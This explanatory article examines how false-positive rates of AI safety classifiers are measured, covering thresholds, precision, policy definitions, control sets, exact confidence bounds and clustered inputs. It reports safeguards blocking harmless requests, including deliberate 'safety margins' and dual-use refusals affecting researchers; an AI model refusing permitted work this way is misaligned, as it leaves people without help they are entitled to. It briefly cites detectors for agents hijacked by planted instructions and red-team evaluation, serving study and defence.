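# False-positive rates of AI safety classifiers: what tests on harmless control inputs can and cannot show

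## What a false-positive rate measures

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores an input to an AI model, or a whole exchange with the model, for danger under a written policy. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their language models to stop requests for help with, for example, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Classifiers also flag some harmless inputs, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that a classifier flags. Developers often report it as a single percentage from a test on a small set of chosen inputs. The same classifier's FPR can change tenfold or more depending on the inputs, the unit of counting or the definition of "harmless".

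### From score to action

A classifier produces a number, and an operator has to turn that number into a decision. The operator picks a threshold and attaches an action to every score above it. The classifier, its threshold and the action together form a gate. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write out the step for a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects (here Google's Gemini). The probe computes a score f(X) from the activations X and adds a constant b, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. With a threshold τ, the rule is:

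flag if σ(f(X) + b) > τ, otherwise pass

Some gates score the model's answer as well as the request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the AI company Anthropic that rescores the answer at every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts it off at the first score above the threshold. The gate therefore has many chances to cut off a long harmless answer by mistake.

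Other systems chain several classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe that takes little compute scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. A weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) then determines whether the user gets a refusal, and about 0.05% of queries are refused. Counting only the probe's flags would overstate refusals about a hundredfold.

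A system can block a flagged request, send it to a human reviewer, or fall back to a less capable model. OpenAI's moderation models return a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. In its documentation, OpenAI advises developers to treat these scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. Developers who set custom thresholds may need to recalibrate them when OpenAI upgrades the underlying model. A false positive disrupts a user less under fallback than under a block, but both count equally toward the FPR.

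### The four outcomes

A clean input is one that the policy allows. Every input is either clean or dangerous, and the gate either flags it or lets it pass:

| | Gate flags | Gate passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous input** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Clean input** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The false-positive rate is

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

The denominator of a false-positive rate includes only harmless inputs. XSTest, a public test set for excessive refusal, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so *Safety for Whom?* (2026) computes over-refusal on only the 250 safe prompts. A system that refused 25 of them would have a rate of 10%, whereas dividing by all 450 prompts would give 5.6%.

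The true-positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of dangerous inputs that the gate catches. The flag rate is the share of all inputs, clean or not, that it flags. Operators can read the flag rate directly off live traffic, where nobody has labelled the requests, and the 0.05% of Cunningham and colleagues is a figure of this kind. If a fraction π of the traffic is dangerous, then

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

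Since the first term cannot be negative, the FPR is at most the flag rate divided by (1 − π). When dangerous inputs are rare, a low flag rate therefore guarantees a low FPR, but only for that traffic.

Raising the threshold lowers the FPR but lets more attacks through, so the FPR partly reflects how the developer weighed false positives against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false positives on prompts unrelated to cybersecurity, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false positives on harmless questions about cybersecurity. With these weights, a security student should expect more wrong flags from such a classifier than other users.

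A classifier's false-positive rate (FPR) depends on the kind of harmless input it is tested on, even at a fixed threshold. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) that an attacker has redirected with planted instructions. At one fixed threshold, one of their detectors flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of benign sessions from the benchmark's "hard negative" class. Neither figure is the detector's "true" FPR, because the rate depends on the classifier, the threshold, the policy and the population of inputs together. A reported rate is incomplete unless it specifies all four.

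### Requests, sessions and users

Suppose a gate wrongly flags a share q of clean requests, and a session contains m of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that a session contains at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − q)^m

With q = 0.05% and m = 100, this comes to about 4.9%. A developer can describe the same gate as wrong once in 2,000 requests or once in about 20 sessions.

Real errors are not independent. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, and a flagged request that stays in the conversation can trigger the gate again. Flags therefore cluster in the same sessions, and fewer sessions contain any than if errors were independent. An average rate of 0.05% per request implies only that between 0.05% and 5% of 100-request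 sessions have a flag. The share is 0.05% if the gate flags every request in a few sessions and none in the others, and 5% if no session has more than one flag.

Converting a per-session rate to a per-request rate also depends on how many requests a session contains. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If each request triggers them independently, a rate of 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.5% of requests for ten-request sessions and about 0.05% for hundred-request sessions. The 5% figure also includes sessions that the policy meant to catch, so it is a flag rate rather than a false-positive rate.

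A false-positive rate also changes when it counts users instead of messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. These are estimates of how common such conversations are, not error rates, but the same arithmetic applies to false positives.

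### Why most flags can be false

Most of a gate's flags can be wrong even when its FPR is low. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a gate catches 90% of them with an FPR of 0.1%. It flags 90 dangerous requests and about 1,000 of the 999,900 clean ones, so about 1,000 of its roughly 1,090 flags are false.

So 999 in every 1,000 clean requests pass, and yet eleven flags in every twelve are mistakes. The first figure matters to a user who wants an answer, the second to a reviewer who has to read the flags or to a company that wants to suspend accounts on the strength of them. The share of flags that are correct is the precision, which follows from the two error rates and the prevalence π:

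precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The FPR would have to fall to 0.009% for half the flags in the example to be correct. OpenAI uses a medical comparison to make the same point about its detection of mental-health emergencies. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, because each axis is a rate within one class. The detector of Abbasi and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision at the chosen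 threshold is 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) showed that ROC plots can mislead readers when negatives far outnumber positives, because readers misinterpret specificity (1 − FPR).

AUROC also averages over thresholds that no operator would use. If a classifier gives its highest scores to one clean input in a thousand and its next highest to all the dangerous inputs, its AUROC is 0.999. But an operator who needs an FPR below 0.1% will catch no dangerous inputs with it.

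The only way to learn a gate's FPR is to apply its actual rule to clean inputs and count the flags. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes published software that instead interpolated between points on the ROC curve. For one simple classifier, the software reported an FPR of 50.0%, but a direct count gave 23 flags in 1,500 clean inputs, or 1.5%. The mistake affected the rates at a fixed threshold but not the ranking that AUROC measures, so someone who looked only at the AUROC would have had no reason to notice it.

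### The policy decides what counts as an error

Before anyone can calculate a false-positive rate, someone has to sort the inputs into harmless and dangerous. Developers use a written policy to do this. The policy that Sharma and colleagues used, which they call a constitution, lists permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. Another policy would sort the same inputs differently. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies five policies to one set of 62 image pairs. The share of images labeled unsafe ranges from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a couple embracing. Public benchmarks also have their own policies, so a flag that counts as a false positive on one benchmark can be correct on another. When *CourtGuard* (2026) checked several benchmarks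 against a single set of rules, some labels changed, often because the datasets assumed different policies or because the case was borderline.

A false positive is harder to define when the developer intends the block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on "a set of requests that we know are likely benign", which it calls a safety margin. The margin makes it less likely that a dangerous request gets through, and an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. A user would consider a block inside the margin a false positive, and Anthropic uses the same term even though it intends such blocks.

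The FPR depends heavily on whether margin requests count as clean. Suppose that users ask 10,000 harmless biology questions, that 2,000 of these lie in the margin, and that the gate flags all 2,000 along with 80 others. If margin requests count as clean, the FPR is 2,080 in 10,000, or 20.8%. If the developer treats the margin as part of the policy, those 2,000 requests are excluded and the FPR is 80 in 8,000, or 1%. Under the second convention, a developer could widen the margin, block more harmless questions, and report a lower rate. The first convention is therefore more useful. Under it, the written rules about content determine what is clean, and a deliberate block on clean content still counts as a false positive.

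Anthropic also restricts dual-use requests, which could serve either research or an attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) puts virology, toxicology and molecular design in this group and defines a false positive as a flag on "out-of-scope content". A block on a vaccine researcher's legitimate virology question therefore counts as correct under the policy, and no FPR will include it. Anthropic rewrote its biology constitution after launch to allow more benign uses, and such a change can turn a correct flag into a false positive, or the reverse, even when the question is the same. FPRs from before and after the rewrite are comparable only if the testers apply one set of labels to both.

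### Three sources of clean inputs

A control set is a collection of harmless inputs that testers run through a classifier to see how often it flags them. Testers can choose these inputs in several ways.

Testers can choose hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that resemble dangerous ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that uses the word "kill" for ending a computer process. Its classifier had an FPR of 4.8% on XSTest, which corresponds to 12 of the 250 safe prompts. The hard negatives of Kramár and colleagues include questions about how a historical data breach happened and requests to review code for vulnerabilities, which security experts selected and labelled. Such sets show which harmless inputs a classifier tends to mistake for dangerous ones. Because testers picked the inputs for their difficulty, the resulting rate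 is not meant to describe everyday use. OpenAI similarly warns that, on its own deliberately hard tests of model responses, "error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

Testers can take ordinary benign inputs from public datasets. These are closer to everyday use than inputs chosen because they resemble something dangerous, but they still reflect the choices of whoever collected them, and the datasets differ from one another. Variants of the classifier in *PGuard* (2026) flagged on average 3.7% to 5.1% of the queries in benign text traffic, but only 0.1% to 0.6% in benign traffic that combined text with other media.

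The remaining source is live traffic. Throughout December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues used shadow deployment: they ran a gate on real requests and recorded its flags without acting on them. Such a sample comes from the users the gate will affect, but it has no labels, so someone has to judge which flagged requests were clean. It also covers only one product in one period.

A claim about false positives usually concerns a target population, such as next month's requests to a particular product, but the evidence for it often comes from hard negatives or a public dataset. Even a very precise rate measured on one of these sources doesn't by itself establish the rate on another.

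## How much a count from a control set can prove

Suppose for now that a control set is a random sample of the target population and leaves out no kind of input. If a classifier flags k of the n harmless inputs in the set, the observed rate k/n differs from the true false-positive rate only by chance. Chance matters a lot in a small set. For example, a classifier with a true false-positive rate of 1% flags nothing in 37% of samples of 100 harmless inputs.

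### Zero flags

If the gate flags each clean input with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no flags at all is

P(0 flags) = (1 − p)^n

This chance shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier flags none of n independently sampled harmless inputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher rate would have produced at least one flag in more than 95% of such tests. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

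| Clean inputs, no flags | 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of no flags if the FPR is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 98% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | almost 0 |

A gate with an FPR of 0.1% gets through 300 inputs without a flag about three times in four.

The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh samples, the bound would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the formula to a detector of AI-written text, warns that the bound does not give a probability for the true rate or predict that the next test will also find no errors.

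Turned round, the formula gives the number of inputs that a claim requires. Any flags push the number up:

| To show an FPR below | With 0 flags | With 1 flag | With 2 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

These are minimum sizes, and even a gate that meets the 0.1% standard will often flag at least one of 2,995 inputs. A gate with a true FPR of 0.05% gets through that many without a flag only 22% of the time. The tester also can't keep adding inputs after a flag until the bound is low enough, because the formula assumes a size fixed in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions* points out that stopping rules that depend on the results need a different, sequential method. The inputs must also be ones that developers haven't used to tune the gate. If they adjusted the threshold until the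 control set produced no flags, the count of zero is a result of that adjustment and doesn't show how often the gate would flag new harmless inputs.

### One flag or more

For non-zero counts, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer flags would have probability α, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more flags would have probability α. A one-sided 95% bound uses α = 5% at the upper end only, and a two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% at each end. Software computes the upper limit as the 1 − α quantile of the beta distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k) and the lower limit as the α quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1). *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the lower limit in this form. Statisticians call the interval exact because it comes from the binomial distribution, without a normal approximation.

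Chen (2026) tested the prompt classifier described in *COGNIT-Guard* on 238 harmless legal and compliance questions in Chinese, many with alarming vocabulary. One question was whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. The classifier flagged one of the 238, a false-positive rate of 0.42%. The exact two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01% to 2.32%, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly one error in 10,000 questions to one in 43.

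The set was still large enough to compare COGNIT-Guard with an older classifier, which flagged 14 of the same 238 questions, or 5.9%. Its interval does not overlap with COGNIT-Guard's. A few hundred inputs can be enough to show that one classifier produces far fewer false positives than another, even when the better classifier's own rate is uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred.

Chen also reports some rates of 0.00%. A version built on a different model flagged none of the 238 questions, which gives a one-sided upper bound of 1.25%. This does not establish that it makes fewer errors than the version with one flag. In a test on a live server, the full system flagged none of 48 harmless questions, which gives a bound of 6.1%. The 0.00% from the live test is therefore weaker evidence of a low FPR than the 0.42% from the larger set.

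Published bounds also differ because authors use different intervals. Ndebugre (2026), in *BACGUARD*, describes a proxy that sits in front of a web application and blocks requests for data that the user has no right to see, sometimes with the help of a language model. It blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests, and Ndebugre gives a 95% upper bound of 0.22%. The rule of three gives 0.17%. The difference comes from the formula. Ndebugre uses Wilson intervals elsewhere in the paper, and 0.22% matches the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval, an approximation that for zero flags reduces to

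z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

The square of 1.96 is 3.84, so this is roughly a "rule of 3.84" instead of the rule of three. Most of the difference comes from using a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. An exact two-sided interval gives an upper limit of 0.213%.

A single paper can use both one-sided and two-sided limits. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) propose a protocol for closed-loop evaluations, in which the tested system's behaviour determines what data the evaluators see. In their simulation, a monitor that looked for faults in the components of a decision-making policy reported no stable false fault in any of 20 healthy components. They give a one-sided exact upper limit of 13.9% for this result, which is below the 20% tolerance they had fixed beforehand. For a different check, also with 0 events in 20, they give a two-sided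 interval with an upper end of 16.8%.

| Result | Published upper limit | Exact, one-sided | Exact, two-sided | Wilson, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGNIT-Guard, 1 in 238 | 2.34% | 1.98% | 2.32% | 2.34% |
| BACGUARD, 0 in 1,732 | 0.22% | 0.173% | 0.213% | 0.221% |
| Closed-loop protocol, 0 in 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 16.1% |

A one-sided bound suits a claim that the rate is below some value. The choice of bound rarely changes a conclusion, but readers comparing two bounds should check that both come from the same formula.

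### Inputs that share a source

The calculations so far assume independent inputs. Zhu and Chang's simulation ran the components under three levels of demand, which gave 54 usable combinations of component and demand, again with no false faults. Counting these combinations instead of components lowers the upper limit to 5.4%, but Zhu and Chang report that figure only as a description and base their safety claim on the 20 components. A component's results are likely to be similar across levels of demand, so the 54 combinations are probably not independent.

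*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a rule-based screen for plans to edit human genomes. The screen allows a plan, flags it for human review or refuses it. It refused none of the 288 legitimate research plans it was tested on. If the plans are independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrongful refusal is 1.03%.

The plans came from three templates. The first produced 280 plans to knock out a single gene, identical except for the gene's name. The second produced seven plans to delete a long stretch of DNA, identical except for the length of the deletion. The third produced one plan, for a mouse model of a disease. A rule that passes one knockout plan will probably pass the next, because almost everything it checks is the same. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues therefore also calculated the bound with the three templates as the independent units. With zero refusals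 in three, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63.2%.

The 63.2% bound is high because three templates can rule out very little. It is not evidence that the screen refuses most legitimate plans. The 1.03% bound narrowly misses the team's nominal target of 1%. Eleven more gene names in the first template would have brought it below 1%, but they would not have tested how the screen treats other kinds of research. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues publish both bounds, claim no guarantee for deployment, and write that a general bound would need an independently assembled evaluation "rather than further variants of the same templates".

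The 280 knockout plans do test whether particular gene names provoke a refusal, but the names come from a table that the screen itself uses, so they are not a random sample of the genes researchers study. The count also covers only refusals, so it would miss any plan that the screen sent to human review, which would also be a false positive under the definition of a flag used here.

Statisticians call inputs with a common source a cluster, and they measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect. Suppose n inputs come in clusters of m, and let ρ, the intraclass correlation, be the correlation between the outcomes of two inputs from the same cluster. With independent inputs, the variance of the observed share of flags would be p(1 − p)/n. Each input now also covaries with the m − 1 others in its cluster, which multiplies the variance by

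design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is n divided by this factor. Clustering has no effect when ρ = 0. When ρ = 1, every input in a cluster has the same outcome, so the effective sample size is the number of clusters.

The formula assumes clusters of equal size, but BioFirewall's three clusters contain 280, 7 and 1 plans. If all plans from the same template have the same outcome, the variance of the overall share refused is p(1 − p) × (280² + 7² + 1²)/288², or about 0.95 p(1 − p), compared with p(1 − p) for a single plan. The 288 plans then provide about as much evidence about the share refused as one independent plan, fewer than the three that equal clusters would give.

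Most control sets lie between the extremes. Take 300 clean inputs with no flags, written as 30 families of ten paraphrases each:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from effective size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 39 | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The last two columns differ because the design effect describes a variance, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no flags. A beta-binomial model computes that chance directly, with each family's flag rate drawn from a beta distribution. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises evaluators to run Clopper–Pearson only on the actual count and to use a model like this for the adjusted bound. The effective sample size is still a useful quick check.

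The value of 0.74 in the table was measured, but on mathematics problems rather than safety classifiers. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied school mathematics problems built from templates, each with many variants that use different names and numbers. One language model's outcomes on variants of the same template had a ρ of about 0.74. The model's score on 100 problems varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

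By contrast, on a set of programming tasks grouped by software project, the median ρ across 129 systems was only 0.034. Neither figure transfers directly to safety classifiers, which usually flag harmless inputs far more rarely than models fail at mathematics or programming. But paraphrases of one harmless question are more like variants of a template than tasks from the same project, so assuming a low ρ for them would need evidence.

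Repeated runs of the same input can make a control set look larger than it is. In one BACGUARD experiment, Ndebugre ran 27 harmless requests 30 times each, and the main version of the system blocked none of them in 810 decisions. Treating the decisions as independent trials gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.37% on the false-positive rate. The bound rises to 10.5% if each request counts as one trial. The higher bound is the better guide to new requests, because fixed rules make most of this version's decisions and repetition barely tests them. Ndebugre writes that the intervals from repeated runs measure consistency, not generalisation.

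Clusters can also be hard to detect. Chen removed exact duplicates from the data before testing COGNIT-Guard, but this does not remove reworded versions of the same question. If several of the 238 questions were close variants, the interval of 0.01% to 2.32% would be too narrow.

### What a clean result can certify

Kaur analyzes the opposite error, asking what red-teamers can conclude when they send a model dangerous prompts and see no harmful answers. The same arithmetic applies to flags on clean inputs, because (1 − p)^n does not depend on which event failed to occur.

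Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a test that finds no errors in a system with an unacceptable error rate. With 250 prompts, the size of XSTest's safe half, the chance of this is 8.1% if the true error rate is 1%, and 77.9% if it is 0.1%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires 299 prompts at a true rate of 1%, 2,995 at 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%, the same sizes as for the upper bounds above.

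A clean result can also be treated as evidence between two specific rates. Suppose a gate's FPR is either p or half of p. After n clean inputs without a flag, the odds on the higher rate change by the factor

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

A tester needs 138 harmless inputs without a flag to halve the odds that a classifier's false-positive rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and 458 to cut those odds tenfold. The same reductions for 0.1% against 0.05% require 1,386 and 4,602 inputs. If the classifier flagged none of 250 harmless prompts, the odds that its rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% would fall by only about 12%.

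The same comparison shows that a test can be evidence for a lower FPR even if it produces a false positive. One flag in 520 inputs is nearly seven times as likely if the gate's FPR is 0.5% as if it is 1%, since a gate with a rate of 1% would flag about five on average. But the same result is evidence for an FPR of 0.1% over 0.05%, because it is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate.

Some of Kaur's conclusions do not carry over to false positives. Kaur argues that no benchmark of feasible size can provide the evidence needed for very rare harms, because with at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds on a harm rate below about 0.0014%. Harmless inputs are much easier to collect than good attacks, and a busy product receives far more than 100,000 of them. The difficulty with false positives is drawing a fair sample and labelling it.

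Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, needs those odds to fall a hundredfold. At a rate of 1% that takes 915 prompts, and at 0.1% it takes 9,204. Few developers would consider an excess of false positives that serious, so they can accept weaker evidence. Hardly anyone doubts that a classifier's false-positive rate is above zero, so a single false positive proves little, whereas a single reproduced harmful answer proves that a model can give it, whatever the rate.

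Kaur's warning about what counts as one trial applies fully here. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each adapted to the last response, has run one trial, and so has a tester who rewrites one harmless question a hundred times trying to get it flagged.

### Error bars for small or clustered sets

The 95% confidence interval in most introductory textbooks is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of inputs. If the classifier flags none of the inputs, this interval contains only zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this method for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals from 100 items contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage is much lower when the true rate is near zero. If the FPR is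 0.1%, 74% of 300-input tests have no flags, and the textbook interval misses the true rate in all of them.

The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times, has the same flaw, because resampling 300 zeros yields only zeros. For this reason, Mahaboob Ali and colleagues switched to exact intervals for groups without errors.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones with a uniform prior, and consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval too wide. With no flags, the one-sided Bayesian bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). This is the exact bound for n + 1 inputs, so it barely differs from the exact bound for n. The Wilson bound can be too low when there are no flags. For BACGUARD, the one-sided Wilson bound would be 0.156%, but a gate with a true FPR of 0.16% would pass 1,732 independent requests without a block 6.2% of the time, which is more than the 5% a 95% bound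 should allow. The slightly higher exact bound is therefore safer for guaranteeing that a rate is below some limit.

For clustered data, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for the clusters. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluation statistics, these can be more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors, which corresponds to a design effect above nine. Other papers resample whole clusters. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) computes intervals for false-positive rates by resampling families of related cases, and its main held-out set has 44 families. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because the paraphrases of one question are not independent.

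These remedies need a fair number of clusters and some variation in the results. With ten templates, resampling templates raised the coverage of Qiu's intervals from about 50% to only 85%. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from other problems and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, coverage reached 93%. If the classifier flags nothing, ρ has to be estimated from other data, because every cluster has the same result and the test contains no information about ρ. The clustered standard error is also zero in that case.

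Testers can estimate ρ from an earlier version of the gate, or from the same gate at a lower threshold, where it flags enough clean inputs to show whether the flags cluster. The correlation may differ at the real threshold, so it is safer to use a range of values than a single one. In Qiu's results, with a ρ of 0.74, going from five to ten variants per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%, which suggests that adding new templates helps far more than adding new variants.

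An error bar also depends on what the rate is meant to describe. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models for benchmark results. They distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from generalised accuracy, and the two need different estimates of uncertainty. BioFirewall's refusal rate on its own 288 plans is exactly zero, with no uncertainty, because fixed rules give the same answer every time. The bounds of 1.03% and 63.2% are attempts to estimate the rate for plans outside that set.

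Readers can repeat such calculations only if developers publish the counts. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator, and it came without information on how the outcomes were correlated. Kaur's reporting template includes the unit of counting, the number of units, the number of events, the number of answers generated per prompt, an estimate of ρ, an exact bound and a bound adjusted for clustering. For a false-positive test, the events are flags on clean inputs, and the other entries stay the same.

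## Inputs the control set does not cover

The bounds so far assume that the control set is a random sample of the target population, but most control sets leave out whole kinds of harmless input. Chen's 238 control questions all concern law and compliance, so even zero false positives on them would give no information about how often COGNIT-Guard flags a request to debug a program.

### A weighted sum over strata

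Divide the clean inputs in the target population into strata, which are groups that do not overlap and together include every clean input. Let w_k be the share of clean inputs that fall in stratum k, and f_k the share of those that the gate flags. The overall rate is then

FPR = Σ w_k f_k, where Σ w_k = 1

A control set can be used to estimate the false-positive rate f_k only for the strata it samples. It can't be used to estimate the weight of each stratum, because the weights depend on what people send to the product. Suppose a gate flags 5% of harmless chemistry questions and 0.1% of other harmless inputs. Its overall FPR is 0.15% if chemistry questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, and 1.08% if they make up 20%.

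The mix of inputs in a control set doesn't show how common each kind of input is in real use, because the testers chose the mix. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives average false-positive rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for a probe, weighting equally five collections of harmless mathematics, coding, science and general instruction prompts. A product whose users mostly ask about their medicines receives a very different mix, and most of its traffic may be unlike anything in the five collections.

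A control set sometimes omits the kind of input that matters most for testing a particular rule. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a system with a rule for conversations that escalate over several turns. Its over-refusal test used only XSTest, whose prompts are single messages, and more prompts of that kind would not show how the rule treats harmless longer conversations. The paper's limitations section lists the rule's false positives in such conversations as "unmeasured".

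### Limits that need no further assumption

Suppose the control set is a random sample from a share c of clean traffic and contains nothing from the rest. Then

FPR = c × (rate on covered inputs) + (1 − c) × (rate on uncovered inputs)

The test shows that the rate on covered inputs lies between l and u. The rate on uncovered inputs could be anything from 0 to 1, and putting in these two extremes gives

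c·l ≤ FPR ≤ c·u + (1 − c)

With c = 90% and u = 0.1%, the upper limit is 0.09% + 10% = 10.09%. A sample ten times as large could lower u to 0.01%, but the upper limit would fall only to 10.009%.

| Clean inputs, no flags | u | Upper limit if c = 90% | Upper limit if c = 99% | Upper limit if c = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 10.9% | 1.99% | 1.10% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10.09% | 1.10% | 0.20% |
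| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10.009% | 1.01% | 0.11% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Testing 299 inputs drawn from 99% of the harmless traffic can establish a tighter upper limit on the overall false-positive rate than testing unlimited inputs drawn from 90% of it, because the classifier might flag every input in the part that was not sampled.

The 10.09% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate. The FPR would be that high only if the gate flagged every uncovered input, which is unlikely, but the control set can't rule it out. An operator can often get a tighter upper bound from the flag rate on live traffic. Outsiders usually have only the control set, and they also need a sample of the traffic to estimate c.

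Economists call this situation partial identification, in which the data narrow a quantity to a range, but more data of the same kind will not narrow it to a point. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, which disappears as a sample grows. Only better data can reduce an identification problem.

Early COVID-19 testing is an extreme case. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, pointed out that without any assumption about untested people, the range of possible infection rates was at least 99.5 percentage points wide. They then assumed that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones, since tests went mostly to people with symptoms or known contacts. Even with this highly credible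 assumption and a plausible range for the tests' accuracy, the infection rate in Illinois could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 51.7%.

### How a larger sample can mislead

Suppose a control set covers the kinds of input that make up 90% of clean traffic, and a gate flags 0.05% of those inputs and 5% of the rest. Its overall FPR is 0.545%. A control set of 300 inputs will probably produce no flags, which gives an upper bound of 0.99%, above the overall rate. With 3,000 inputs, the tester should expect one or two flags, which give an upper bound of 0.16% or 0.21%. Both bounds are correct for the covered inputs, but they are below the overall rate, so a tester who applied either to all traffic would underestimate the FPR.

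If people with certain opinions are more likely to answer a survey, extra respondents shrink the error bar without removing the bias. Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines this paradox in a poll on the 2024 US presidential election. If the sampled fraction of the population and the correlation between opinion and response stay fixed, the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. In the poll, states with bigger samples had bigger errors in Donald Trump's predicted vote share. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found the same paradox in surveys about COVID-19 vaccination.

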